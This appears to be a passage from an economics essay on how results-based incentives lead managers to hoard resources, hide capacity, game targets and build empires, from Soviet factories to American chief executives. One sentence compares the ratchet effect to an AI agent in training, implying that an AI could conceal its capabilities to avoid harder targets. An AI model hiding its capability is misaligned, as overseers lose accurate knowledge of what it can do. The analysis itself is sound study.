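next year's target = *q* + λ(*y* − *q*)

where λ is the share of any excess that they add to the target. If λ is 0.4, a factory that beats its target by ten units gets a target four units higher next year.

An extra unit this year earns the director *b*. It also raises next year's target by λ, which costs him *b*λ. If output then returns to its old level, the target gradually comes back down, so the loss is *b*λ(1 − λ) in the second year, *b*λ(1 − λ)² in the third, and so on. Let *r* be the rate at which he discounts later income. At *r* = 0.1, for example, 110 rubles next year are worth 100 to him now. The value today of all the later losses is

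*b*[λ/(1 + *r*) + λ(1 − λ)/(1 + *r*)² + …] = *b*λ/(*r* + λ)

Subtracting this from *b* leaves

*b* × *r*/(*r* + λ)

With a bonus of 100 rubles, λ = 0.4 and *r* = 0.1, the director loses 40 rubles next year, then 24, then 14.4, and so on. These losses eventually add up to the full 100, so the bonus works like a loan, and he gains only because he gets the money before he repays it. At his discount rate, the repayments are worth 80 rubles today, which leaves him a fifth of the bonus. If he raises output permanently, he also keeps a fifth of what the bonus would be worth without the ratchet, because the target rises only gradually to his new level of output.

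The director may do better to store the extra unit and leave it out of his report. If the unit has a one-in-five chance of later saving a 300-ruble bonus, storing it is worth 60 rubles to him, while reporting it is worth 20. The formula also applies only if the bonus keeps rising with output above the target. If the director received a fixed bonus for meeting the plan and nothing more for beating it, reporting extra output would earn him nothing now and cost him later.

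The ratchet depends on the director expecting to face the later targets. If he moves to another post at the end of this year, he keeps all 100 rubles. If he stays for one more year, he keeps about 64, and for two more years, about 44. A single target would give him a reason to build up enough stock to meet it, but a series of targets also gives him a reason to conceal how much the factory can produce and to maintain the contacts he will need next year. An AI agent in training lacks this added reason if its environment resets after every episode.

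The planners could restore the full bonus by promising never to raise a target because of good results (λ = 0), but the director would have to believe them. Laffont and Tirole (1988) explain why such a promise is hard to make credible. Contracts are costly to write and cannot cover every contingency, so somebody keeps the discretion to decide later and can then use what others have revealed. They also point out that earlier models such as Weitzman's did not use an optimal incentive scheme, so a planner who chose the rule more cleverly might do better than the formula implies.

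Evidence from outside the Soviet Union suggests that the ratchet effect depends on competition in the labour market. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which employers could respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. The ratchet effect was substantial without labour market competition and nearly disappeared with it, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. This is probably because productive workers can leave if their employer raises the requirement. A Soviet director could change factories, but the same planners would still set his targets.

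*The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2022) used nine annual surveys of high-level managers and executives, from 2011 to 2019. It measured how difficult managers thought their targets were, because a target raised after a good year may be no harder to reach if business has improved. Managers found their next target easier after a good year, the opposite of what the ratchet effect predicts, and this was more pronounced where long-term commitments were more credible. These were managers' own perceptions, but the finding suggests that employers can use past results to set targets without punishing success if they can make believable promises.

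### Hoarding without a bonus

Kornai, whose early research had supported Berliner's description, later explained shortage without relying on bonuses. Socialist states usually covered a firm's losses through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit, an arrangement he called a soft budget constraint. A firm that expects a rescue has little reason to economize, so it asks for all the materials it can get. When every firm does this, materials run short, so firms stockpile them, which makes the shortage worse.

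In the steel example, the director wants a reserve because of the bonus, which makes the reserve worth 60 rubles a month to him. The soft budget constraint removes a reason not to keep one, since he might risk a late delivery if the factory had to pay the 500 rubles a month and his own income fell with its profits. Neither the bonus nor the soft budget constraint would lead him to keep a reserve if the steel always arrived on time. Kornai's and Berliner's explanations are therefore compatible, but they imply different results if the state abolished the bonus. On Kornai's account, most of the hoarding should continue.

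Harrison and Kim question the strongest version of Kornai's theory, in which firms could count on the state for all the money they needed. If that were true, directors would not have worked so hard to extract extra payments from their customers. Directors wanted this money because they could spend it as they liked, whereas official funds had planned uses. A director could therefore be safe from bankruptcy and still be short of what he needed to meet the plan.

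Walder notes that Chinese factory directors did not receive the large bonuses for meeting quotas that Berliner had seen as a primary motive for Soviet managers' behaviour. Rushing at the end of the month was much less common in China, especially by the 1970s. But China's plans were also less demanding, so the difference may have nothing to do with bonuses. From the mid-1960s, Chinese factories got less of their material through the plan and built more stable ties with other suppliers. This suggests that unreliable official supplies are enough to make managers seek out allies, even without large quota bonuses.

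A director's bonus was only one reward for results. Granick (1978) observed that Soviet administrators above the enterprise level had no similar bonus scheme. Yet according to Harrison, local party and government officials were often ready to help conceal a failed plan, because their own promotion depended on reporting that the factories and farms below them had succeeded.

The best-known case began in 1958, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965. National deliveries would have to rise from 8 million to more than 20 million tons. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in the province of Riazan, made ambitious promises that Khrushchev publicly endorsed, and other regions made similar promises. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses. Officials counted the same meat more than once as it moved between provinces,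 and also counted deliveries that had not yet happened. The scandal became public in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself.

The Riazan affair was mostly gaming, but it shows that abolishing cash bonuses would not have ended results-based incentives in the Soviet Union. A director with no bonus would still have wanted a reserve of steel as long as careers depended on meeting the plan.

### What factories took from the shops

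Harrison and Kim tested whether pressure to meet targets changed how directors used their extra resources. Soviet planning became less demanding from the mid-1970s, and they expected directors under less pressure to spend less of their unofficial money on production and more on consumption. Factories and other institutions were buying retail goods that planners had intended for households, a practice economists call siphoning. Harrison and Kim estimated its extent by comparing official retail sales with what families said they had bought, and treated the gap as purchases by institutions.

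| Goods | Useful in production? | Estimated share siphoned, 1980 (%) | 1985 (%) | 1989 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and footwear | No | 10.5 | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| Tobacco | No | 43.5 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| Food | No | 16.8 | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| Light cars | Yes | 36.0 | 40.9 | 33.9 |
| Furniture | Yes | 25.2 | 19.0 | 21.4 |

As the plans became easier, siphoning increased for all three groups of goods that were useful only for consumption. It ended the decade slightly lower for the two groups that factories could also use. This fits the idea that directors had been gathering resources partly to meet their targets, but there are only five groups of goods, and the share of cars siphoned rose before it fell. Families may also under-report what they spend on tobacco, which would make the estimate of tobacco siphoning too high. The Soviet economy also changed in many other ways during the 1980s.

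Total siphoning rose even as the pressure eased, from 16 per cent of retail sales of consumer goods in 1969 to 23 per cent in 1980 and 26 per cent in 1989. The targets therefore seem to explain what directors did with the resources better than the total amount gathered. Even so, Soviet factories remain the clearest human case of people gathering resources because it helps them hit a target. The bonus did not depend on the size of the stock, but a stock of steel or a friendly supplier was obviously useful for meeting the plan.

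Harrison and Kim argue that higher targets could even limit how much factory directors enriched themselves. Workers usually knew about a director's illegal deals, and he needed their cooperation to meet the plan. If he kept all the money, they could slow down or report him. If he instead spent some of it on extra inputs, everyone could meet the plan with less work. When planners raised the target, he had to put more of the money into production. But if they raised it so far that the plan became impossible, the factory would do better to stop trying. The planners, who could not easily tell a loyal rule-breaker from a thief, had good reason to tolerate deals that increased output.

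Directors were vulnerable despite their resources. Nearly every director had to break rules to meet the plan, so his superiors could usually find evidence against him and keep it in reserve. They were often willing to promote people with compromised pasts because such people were easier to control. The party's investigators made allowances for members the party valued, so a director with a good record might escape punishment, but his superiors made that decision and still held the evidence.

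## Chief executives, acquisitions and firm size

The chief executive of an American company usually earns more when the company is larger, whereas a Soviet director's bonus did not rise when he obtained more steel or workers. In the late 1950s the economist William Baumol proposed that large firms try to sell as much as they can while making an acceptable profit. He thought managers believed their salaries, power and standing depended more on sales than on profits. Economists argued about this for decades. *Executive Compensation and Firm Size* lists several studies that found a link between size and pay, but also notes the rival view that profit matters more.

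Suppose a company makes machines for $20 each and has to cut its price to sell more. Its profit is highest when it sells 40,000 machines at $60, which brings in $2.4 million in revenue and leaves $1.6 million after costs. If it sells 50,000 at $50, revenue rises to $2.5 million but profit falls to $1.5 million. A manager whose pay rises with revenue prefers to sell 50,000, as long as the shareholders accept the lower profit.

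Like the head of an agency in Niskanen's theory, this manager gains from running a larger organization. But shareholders see the firm's profit every year and its share price every day, while a legislature often has no good measure of what an agency's work is worth.

### Cash that managers keep

The financial economist Michael Jensen thought the conflict was worst in companies with more cash than they could use well. His 1986 paper, *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, defines free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs, allowing for the return investors could get elsewhere. If a company earns $100 million in cash and has good uses for $40 million, its free cash flow is $60 million. If the chief executive spends that $60 million on projects worth only 80 cents per dollar, the shareholders are $12 million worse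 off than if they had received the cash, but she has another $48 million of assets to run.

Managers have several reasons to keep the money. Paying it out leaves them with fewer resources and less power. It also makes them more likely to need new capital later, when investors will examine their plans. Executive pay tends to rise as sales grow. And because companies often reward middle managers with promotions rather than bonuses, they need to grow to create new posts. Jensen also cites Gordon Donaldson, who studied 12 large American companies and concluded that their managers tried to maximize the purchasing power at their disposal rather than the value of the firm. This purchasing power is a form of influence because managers can spend it on many things.

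Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. Consumption then fell, and the industry had too much capacity. The ten largest companies still had plenty of cash, with cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. They kept exploring, although estimates of what each dollar spent brought back ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. They also bought companies they knew little about. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, and Exxon bought Vydec, which made office equipment.

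These purchases did badly, partly through bad luck, as Jensen acknowledged. The losses alone do not establish the motive, because an executive who sincerely expected oil prices to keep rising might also have spent too much on exploration. Share prices offer some further evidence, since between 1975 and 1981 they tended to fall when oil companies announced more exploration but rose when industrial companies announced more investment. Investors evidently thought the oil companies were overspending.

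The theory also predicts that many companies will perform unusually well before they make acquisitions, because good performance produces the cash for them. Past results can therefore increase managers' influence even without a bonus, by funding expansion and letting managers avoid investors' questions. In the oil industry, though, much of the success came from higher prices that the managers had not caused.

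Jensen's remedy was debt, which doesn't change what managers want but takes away money they could spend on getting it. A company can borrow money and use it to buy back shares. It then has to pay interest or risk bankruptcy, whereas managers can cut a dividend much more easily. Share prices typically rose by between 2.2 and 21.9 per cent over two days when companies announced various exchanges that increased their debt. But debt makes bankruptcy more likely, and it does little for a fast-growing company with no spare cash. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, credits Jensen with helping to make the governance of American firms more efficient.

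### What a larger company is worth to its chief executive

Economists often put the elasticity of chief executives' pay with respect to company size at about 0.3. Pay is then roughly proportional to size raised to the power 0.3, so a company twice as large pays its chief executive about 23 per cent more.

Suppose a chief executive earns $5 million a year and owns $10 million of her company's shares. She doubles the company's size by buying a rival, but pays too much, and the company's shares lose 5 per cent of their value. If her pay rises with company size in the usual way, she earns about $1.16 million more each year. Her one-time loss on her own shares is $0.5 million, which the raise covers in a little over five months.

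With a $50 million shareholding, she would lose $2.5 million and need more than two years of higher pay to recover it. If she planned to stay for five more years, the deal would leave her worse off only if she held more than about $116 million in shares. These figures ignore tax and interest. Shares discourage bad acquisitions, but an executive may need a very large holding to outweigh a permanent rise in pay.

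The elasticity comes from comparing different companies, and large companies may pay more because they hire better people. An executive who doubles the size of her own company may therefore not get the 23 per cent raise in the example.

### Competition for talent

A good decision is worth more at a large company. An executive who can raise a company's value by 0.1 per cent more than the next candidate adds $1 million at a company worth $1 billion, and $100 million at one worth $100 billion. The larger company can therefore outbid the smaller one for her. Gabaix and Landier built a model on this idea in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2006; final version 2008). In the model, companies compete for executives, the largest companies hire the best ones, and very small differences in talent lead to large differences in pay.

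The model distinguishes between the size of an executive's own company and the size of large companies in general. A simple formula with the same property is

pay = *k* × *T*^0.7 × *S*^0.3

where *S* is the size of her company, *T* the typical size of large companies and *k* a constant. If only her company doubles, her pay rises by 23 per cent. If every large company doubles, the competition for her becomes fiercer too, and her pay doubles. Gabaix and Landier concluded that a sixfold rise in the market value of large American companies could explain the whole sixfold rise in chief executives' pay between 1980 and 2003.

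Later data also fit this account. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat report in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that company values fell by 17 per cent between 2007 and 2009 and chief executives' pay fell by 28 per cent. Over the next two years, values rose by 19 per cent and pay by 22 per cent.

Other researchers doubt that size explains so much. Bebchuk and Grinstein, in *The Growth of Executive Pay*, calculated that average pay in 2003 would have been about half its actual level if its relationship to size, performance and industry had stayed as it was in 1993. The two findings differ partly because they measure different things. If every company doubles in size, the formula above predicts that pay will double, while a comparison based on each company's own size predicts a rise of 23 per cent and leaves the rest unexplained. Shue and Townsend (2016), in *Growth through Rigidity*, offer a simpler explanation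 for much of the increase. Companies tended to grant the same number of share options each year, and the options became far more valuable as share prices rose sharply.

Executives still have an incentive to expand their companies even if competition for talent explains why large companies pay more. In the model, a company that grows can attract a better executive. But an executive who doubles her company's size through a bad acquisition and keeps her job may get the higher pay without being any better. Studies that follow executives through acquisitions are therefore more informative than comparisons of large and small companies.

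### Pay after an acquisition

In *CEO compensation and bank mergers* (2001), Bliss and Rosen studied American bank mergers between 1986 and 1995, when the industry had too much capacity. These mergers generally did not improve the banks' relative performance or produce gains for the acquiring banks' shareholders. Chief executives' pay still rose on balance, mainly because their banks had become larger, and it generally rose even when the merger reduced the share price. This fits the idea that boards pay for size, but a larger bank might also be harder to run, so a pay rise after a poor merger is not necessarily a reward for making it.

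Some boards pay chief executives a bonus for completing an acquisition. Grinstein and Hribar (2004), in *CEO compensation and incentives*, studied such bonuses in deals from 1993 to 1999. According to a thesis by Stam, they found from companies' filings that 39 per cent of acquirers rewarded the chief executive for completing a deal. The bonus was larger for executives who had put in more effort and for those with more power over their boards, but it had no relation to how well the deal turned out. Grinstein and Hribar also found that the more powerful executives made larger deals relative to the size of their companies, and that the stock market reacted worse to the announcements of those deals.

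A board can see effort and a signed contract immediately, but a merger's results may take years to appear. A bonus for completing a deal might therefore be a clumsy attempt to pay for work, though these bonuses can be very large. In a study of Chinese acquisitions, Jiang et al. cite the $20 million bonus that William Harrison received when Chase Manhattan bought J.P. Morgan in 2000. Chase's shares later fell substantially.

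An executive whose pay rose could still end up poorer if her own shares lost enough value. Harford and Li (2007) examined both pay and shareholdings in *Decoupling CEO Wealth and Firm Performance*. According to the University of Washington's *CEOs reap financial benefits from mergers regardless of stock performance* (2007), they compared the acquiring executive's wealth a year before and a year after each of 370 mergers of publicly traded American companies between 1993 and 2000. Wealth included salary, new grants of shares and options, and the value of what she already held.

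In one group of acquirers, shares trailed the market by roughly 52 per cent, yet three-quarters of the chief executives became richer because new shares and options more than made up for the losses on their old ones. A successful merger made them richer still, but since most gained even when their shares did badly, they had a strong financial incentive to make a doubtful deal rather than none.

Option grants were growing quickly in the 1990s, and some of these executives might have become richer without a merger. But Harford and Li found no similar reward for major capital spending, although a new factory enlarges a company too. This suggests that neither the general boom nor company size fully explains the executives' gains. A merger may prompt the board to compare its chief executive with those at larger companies, or give her an occasion to ask for more. In companies with stronger boards,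 pay still fell after the merger when performance was poor.

These studies mostly cover deals from the 1980s and 1990s. Bargeron and Denis (2021), in *Acquisitions and CEO Compensation Changes*, summarize the earlier research as showing that chief executives benefit from acquisitions on average, whatever the quality of the deal. But this doesn't prove that executives make acquisitions in order to benefit.

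### Bonuses for reaching a sales target

*Growth-promoting Bonuses and Mergers and Acquisitions* (Bakke, Kronlund and colleagues, 2025) examines bonuses that companies promise in advance. It covers about 1,200 of the largest listed American companies each year from 2007 to 2017, along with 4,989 of their deals. At any given time, about a third of top executives had a bonus that depended on the company's size. Nearly all of these bonuses used a sales target, and fewer than 3 per cent of the contracts excluded sales gained through acquisitions.

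An executive whose sales are 1 per cent short of the target can therefore buy a small company and collect the bonus. When all the top executives had such bonuses, a company was 4.4 percentage points more likely to make an acquisition in a given year; the average likelihood was 21 per cent. The increase was in small deals, worth less than 2 per cent of the acquirer, about the size an executive needs to reach a typical target. These companies also completed their deals about 27 days faster and were less likely to complete them in the last quarter, when the acquired sales would have had little time to count.

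Boards that want growth might both offer these bonuses and encourage acquisitions. To separate the effect of the bonuses from that of the board's wish for growth, Bakke and colleagues used changes in the value of the dollar. If a company earns 40 per cent of its sales abroad and the dollar falls by 5 per cent, its sales in dollars rise by about 2 per cent without any effort from its executives. This brings them closer to the target, so they have less need to buy another company. In years when the dollar fell sharply, exporters with size bonuses cut back on acquisitions by about nine percentage points relative to other companies.

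That figure is about twice the effect it is supposed to explain, partly because some of the comparison companies bought more when the dollar fell. The dollar can also have fallen sharply in only a few of the 11 years. The direction of the result is therefore more convincing than its size. Still, it is hard to see why a board that only wanted growth would lose interest in acquisitions because of the exchange rate.

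Acquisitions by companies with size bonuses were worse for shareholders. When the target was publicly traded, the acquirer's shares fell 0.21 per cent on average around the announcement if its executives had size bonuses, and rose 0.64 per cent if they did not. Companies with the bonuses chose targets that brought smaller joint gains, though they did not clearly overpay for them. An acquisition added about $212,000 to the payout from each bonus grant, while the fall in the share price cost the average executive about $18,000. By the usual elasticity of pay to firm size, a deal that made the company 2 per cent larger would add only about $30,000 a year to a $5 million salary, so for small deals the sales target can matter much more than the general link between pay and size.

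The study opens with the drug company AbbVie, which bought Pharmacyclics in 2015. Part of the chief executive's $1.8 million bonus depended on a sales target that AbbVie narrowly met and would have missed without the purchase. The example shows how acquired sales can trigger a bonus. But the bonus probably wasn't the reason for this deal, which cost $21 billion, far more than the small purchases for which the study found an effect.

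A sales target is a results-based incentive in which the result is the size of the company. An executive who reaches it by buying another business is doing more than gaming the target, because she still controls that business after the bonus has been paid. She also gets the reward quickly, since the average bonus grant had only 11 months left to run, without waiting for a compliant board or a better contract.

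In the same study, bonuses for earnings had little relation to acquisitions, unlike bonuses for sales. This is some of the clearest evidence that the choice of measure matters. Companies choose which bonuses to offer, so the comparison is not an experiment, but it counts against the idea that rewarding results is enough to make managers build empires. Bakke and colleagues suggest that boards could keep the sales targets but exclude acquired sales from them. They found, however, that boards were no more likely to drop bonuses for size after bad acquisitions than after good ones.

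### When companies could stop reporting foreign profits

Executives may also expand more when shareholders cannot see whether expansion is profitable. A change in American accounting rules in the late 1990s let researchers study this. Before the change, multinational companies had to publish their earnings for each part of the world. Afterward, most could leave out those earnings and publish only their sales and long-lived assets for each part.

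*Managerial Empire Building and Firm Disclosure* (Hope and Thomas, 2008) compared companies that stopped publishing these earnings with companies that continued. About 74 per cent of the sample stopped. Before the change, the two groups had similar foreign sales growth and foreign profit margins. Afterwards, the companies that withheld the figures expanded faster abroad and earned lower margins there. Investors also came to value them less relative to their assets.

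The rule affected information about foreign business only, so domestic business provides a check on the comparison. If the companies that stopped reporting had simply been badly run, their domestic business should have suffered too, but Hope and Thomas found no such difference there. They also found no sign in analysts' forecasts, managers' own forecasts or earlier share returns that one group would do worse.

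But companies chose whether to stop reporting. Executives who already planned an unprofitable expansion may have stopped in order to hide it, in which case the missing figures did not cause the expansion, though they may have protected it from scrutiny. Companies entering new markets may also accept low margins for a while and have good reason to hide them from competitors. Even so, the pattern fits Jensen's theory better than the idea that measuring results leads to expansion, because managers expanded more after shareholders could no longer see a result, and did not need a bigger bonus to do so.

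### Paying executives in shares

If executives expand because their pay follows size, shareholders can tie more of that pay to the share price. The chief executive in the invented example needed a large shareholding before a bad deal hurt her, and share-based pay provides one. *Executive Compensation and Corporate Acquisition Decisions* (Datta, Iskandar-Datta and Raman, 2001) found that acquirers' shares did better, around the announcement and afterwards, when executives received more of their pay in shares and options. These executives also paid lower premiums and bought companies with better growth prospects. The relationship remained after the study controlled for the method of payment for the deals and managers' existing shareholdings.

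*Does equity-based compensation make CEOs more acquisitive?* (2014) reports that executives with more share-based pay made more acquisitions, and larger ones. This might be good for shareholders, since options encourage executives to take risks they would otherwise avoid, but the stock market did not always react positively. Companies with many good opportunities may also prefer to pay executives in shares, which would explain some of the better deals in the earlier study. Share-based pay seems more likely to improve the choice of acquisitions than to reduce their number.

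It also depends on how boards award the shares. Many boards now aim to match what similar companies pay, regardless of performance. *Competitive Pay Policies in CEO Compensation* (Ferrari, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that this practice weakens the long-term link between an executive's wealth and the share price. Suppose a board grants its chief executive $4 million of shares every year. At $100 a share, she receives 40,000. If a bad acquisition halves the price, she receives 80,000 the next year, and if the price returns to $100, those shares are worth $8 million. She still loses money on the shares she already owned, but the larger grant offsets some of the loss.

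## Successful chief executives and the boards that oversee them

A board that makes up for a chief executive's losses with a larger grant of shares may be following a pay policy, but its members may also owe her their seats. Shareholders elect the directors, but they almost always elect the company's own candidates, whom the chief executive has at least approved. She therefore helps choose the people who set her pay and can dismiss her.

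Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how boards chosen in this way can still supervise effectively, as many do. In their model, the chief executive and the directors bargain over supervision, and she has bargaining power only if she seems better than her potential replacements. Her influence comes from past results, so even an executive on a fixed salary could gain it if the directors could see how well the company had done.

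### How good results weaken a board

Directors are unsure at first how able their chief executive is, and they revise their estimate as the company's results come in. When a board seat opens, they negotiate with her, openly or tacitly, over who should fill it. After poor results, they can refuse her candidate and, if she objects, let her go. After good results, her departure would hurt them, so she can hold out for a director who dislikes monitoring. Each such appointment makes the board less likely to investigate her later.

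An invented example shows how quickly the balance can shift. Let a chief executive's ability be the profit she adds each year compared with an average candidate for the job. Among candidates, ability follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of $10 million. Luck also affects each year's profit, and its variance is three times as large. If she has beaten the average by *x* a year for *n* years, the directors' best estimate of her ability is

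*n*/(*n* + 3) × *x*

If a company's result is $20 million above average for one year, the directors attribute most of that to luck and estimate the chief executive's contribution at $5 million. After three such years, they raise their estimate to $10 million.

Suppose the directors could order a review that would reveal her true ability. The review is useful only if it shows that she is worse than an average candidate, because then they would replace her. The table gives the review's value to shareholders, in millions of dollars for each year she would otherwise have stayed.

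| Her record | Estimated advantage over a successor | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|
| New to the job | 0 | 4.0 |
| One year at +20 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Three years at +20 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Three years at +20, then three at −20 | 0 | 2.3 |

If a new chief executive threatened to leave unless the directors dropped the review, they would lose nothing by letting her go. If she made the same threat after three good years, letting her go would mean giving up $10 million a year to keep a review worth $0.25 million. Even directors who cared only about the shareholders would then drop the review.

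The problem first appears in the last row, where the chief executive's advantage has disappeared and the review is worth having again, but the directors who would have ordered it may have left the board. Directors revise their estimate of her ability every year, while an appointment to the board can last much longer.

Actual boards seem to change roughly as the model predicts. Hermalin and Weisbach (2003) concluded in their survey of the research, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, that boards evolve with the chief executive's bargaining power relative to the existing directors, and that the company's performance is an important influence on changes to the board. But performance can alter a board in other ways. For instance, when a company is in trouble, angry investors may insist on new directors, whatever the chief executive's bargaining position.

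### Investments that only one manager can run

A chief executive can also increase her advantage over any successor by changing the company. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, argued that managers put too much of the shareholders' money into assets that they can run better than anyone else. In their example, a railroad has spare cash, and its chief executive is the best person available to run it. She can pay the cash out as dividends or spend it on upgrading the railroad.

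In a hypothetical example, a chief executive can choose between two upgrades. The smaller one costs $100 million and produces assets worth $200 million under her or $160 million under the best successor. The larger one costs $225 million and produces assets worth $300 million under her or $240 million under the successor. Shareholders should prefer the smaller upgrade, which leaves $100 million after its cost instead of $75 million. But the larger one raises the loss from replacing her from $40 million to $60 million. If she can negotiate pay worth 5 per cent of that loss, the larger upgrade earns her an extra $1 million. If she owns 2 per cent of the company, it reduces the value of her shares by only $0.5 million. She would need to own about 4 per cent before the larger upgrade stopped being worthwhile for her.

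The directors may later realize that the chief executive spent too much. By then the money is gone, and dismissing her would reduce the value of the assets from $300 million to $240 million, so they keep her.

This works only if the company cannot easily undo the investment. Shleifer and Vishny point out that hiring workers gives a manager little protection, because a successor can dismiss them. The warehouse manager's ten spare workers would therefore protect her less than her stock system. One of their own examples is a secretary who keeps files in an order nobody else can follow.

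Unwritten promises can make a chief executive hard to replace, just as a specialized plant can. If employees or suppliers trust her personally, some of them may leave when she does. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of the film-maker Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross left. Ross, Warner's chief executive, was one of the best paid in the United States. A written contract would have remained in force whoever ran Warner, so a manager who wants to be indispensable has a reason to leave agreements unwritten.

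In this theory, a larger stake in the company's results reduces entrenchment, because the manager bears more of the cost of bad investments. The theory also explains why managers might like growth even if their pay did not rise with the company's size. They would expand the parts of the business that suited their own skills and might neglect or sell the rest.

The evidence for this motive is indirect. Shleifer and Vishny acknowledged that it would be extremely difficult to reject the simpler explanation that the railroad executive just likes railroads. But they thought it assumed she was free to act on that preference, when holding the post does not by itself let a chief executive do whatever she wants.

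### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Researchers have usually measured a board's independence by counting the directors who are not employees and have no other close ties to the company. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, suspected that a director without such ties might still feel loyal to the chief executive who helped to bring him in. They therefore measured co-option, the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office.

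The study covered about 1,500 large, medium-sized and small listed American companies between 1996 and 2010. On average, 69 per cent of directors were independent by the usual definition, but 47 per cent had joined the board after the chief executive took office. During an executive's time in office, the share of independent directors stayed about the same, while the share who had joined after her rose steadily as new independent directors replaced those who were there when she started. Shareholders who looked only at the usual measure would have missed this change.

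Coles and colleagues then compared years with more and less co-option at the same company. A rise of one standard deviation is about three extra co-opted directors on a board of ten. It went with

- a fall of nearly two-thirds in how strongly poor share returns raised the chance that the chief executive would be forced out
- an increase of about 7 per cent in her pay, or $345,000 a year, without any stronger link between her wealth and the share price
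- an increase of about 3 per cent in the company's capital spending, relative to its average.

The usual measure of board independence explained little about dismissals or pay once the study accounted for co-option, the appointment of directors after the chief executive took office. Independent directors who joined after the chief executive seemed to supervise her no more strictly than directors with company ties who also joined after her. Independent directors who were there before her were associated with lower chief executive pay and a greater risk of dismissal after poor returns.

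The dismissal figures are rough. Companies often describe a sacking as a resignation, so Coles and colleagues counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced. This includes some executives who left for a better job and excludes anyone sacked at 60 or older. The two-thirds figure describes how departures responded to poor returns, and does not mean that co-opted boards lost fewer chief executives overall. In years of average returns, early departures were more common where co-option was high, probably because each new chief executive starts with no co-opted directors and has the most by the time she leaves.

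The finding on capital spending is the weakest of the three. It was no longer statistically significant when the study compared companies within an industry instead of following each company over time. Even if it is right, a 3 per cent increase is too small to call empire-building.

### What managers did when takeovers became harder

A chief executive with a friendly board may still lose her job if another company buys hers. In a hostile takeover, the buyer bypasses the directors and offers to buy shares from the shareholders. During the 1980s many American states passed laws to make this harder. One common type, the business combination law, makes a buyer who has acquired a large stake wait, typically for three to five years, before merging with the company or selling its major assets.

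These laws let economists study what managers do when they have less to fear from takeovers. A company's directors choose their own defences, perhaps because they expect a bid, but a state law protects many companies at once. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used data on individual plants to see what changed under the laws.

An American state's business combination law covers companies incorporated in that state, wherever they operate. Two factories in the same Ohio town can therefore have owners under different laws, if one owner is incorporated in Ohio and the other in New York. When New York passes a law, only the second owner gains protection, while a local recession affects both factories. Comparing the factories helps to separate the effect of the law from local conditions.

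After managers gained protection, wages rose, especially for white-collar workers. An earlier study by the same economists estimated the increase at 1 to 2 per cent. Companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profitability fell.

Companies opened fewer plants once the threat of a takeover receded. If that threat had been holding back empire builders, they should have opened more. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that active empire building may not be the norm and that managers may prefer a quiet life. Closing a plant or resisting a pay claim is unpleasant, and starting a new plant is hard work. The fall in plant closures fits either motive, because an executive guarding an existing empire might also refuse to close old plants.

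The evidence on takeover laws is consistent with the evidence that sales bonuses lead to acquisitions. Those bonuses paid executives to make their companies larger, whereas a takeover law only reduced the penalty for running a company badly.

### Did the laws protect anyone?

The quiet-life finding depends on the assumption that the laws made managers safer. Lawyers have long doubted this assumption, because companies already had a stronger defence called the poison pill, which gives every shareholder except the bidder a right to new shares. This dilutes the bidder's stake and makes the takeover prohibitively expensive. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, accepted the pill in 1985. A board can usually adopt one within a day, so a company without a pill has much the same protection as a company with one. *Shadow Pills, Visible Pill Policy, and Firm Value* (2026)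 argues that studying only the pills companies have adopted may miss much of the economic effect of pills.

Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, accepted part of this criticism. They argued that a takeover law's effect depends on the state's other laws, the company's own defences and what the courts had decided by then. Some companies had also lobbied for the laws that protected them, so those laws were hardly outside events for them. When Karpoff and Wittry accounted for these complications, the conclusions of nine earlier studies changed substantially.

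Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, reproduced their main results on seven measures of company behaviour. In a simple comparison, business combination laws had a statistically significant association with all seven. With the legal controls, three associations remained significant. Companies covered by the laws had more debt and higher overheads, and their assets grew about four percentage points more slowly. The estimated fall in profitability shrank from 1.7 to 0.8 per cent of assets and was no longer significant.

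Slower growth and higher overheads fit the idea of a quiet life quite well. The rise in debt conflicts with a 1999 study by Garvey and Hanka, which found that companies covered by such laws cut their debt substantially. The seven measures did not include wages, plant openings or plant closures, so this exercise did not directly retest Bertrand and Mullainathan's central findings.

Karpoff and Wittry rejected the stronger claim that the laws were redundant. They argued that using a poison pill has drawbacks for managers and directors, so a law that provides protection without one may still matter.

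Baker doubts even the effects that survived. The states passed their laws in different years, which can make the usual statistical method misleading, partly because it compares companies that have just gained protection with companies that already had it. He found that differences between companies often appeared at times that did not fit the passage of a law. Using methods designed for laws passed at different times, he found little evidence of any consistent effect. He also noted that the changes Karpoff and Wittry's controls made to the estimates were small enough to be due to chance, so the apparent loss of four results may be only weak evidence for or against those effects.

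If Baker is right, the laws barely changed how safe managers were, so we can learn little about managers from them. The idea that managers prefer a quiet life would still be plausible, but it would no longer have its best test, and the evidence would not favour empire building instead.

### Telling earned trust from entrenchment

Either entrenchment or earned trust could explain why co-opted boards react less to poor returns. In the invented example, a perfectly independent board would replace a chief executive whose first year is $20 million below average, because her estimated ability is −$5 million. It would keep her if the same bad year followed three good ones, because her estimated ability would still be $5.7 million above a successor's. Her pay should also rise with a good record, because other employers will want her.

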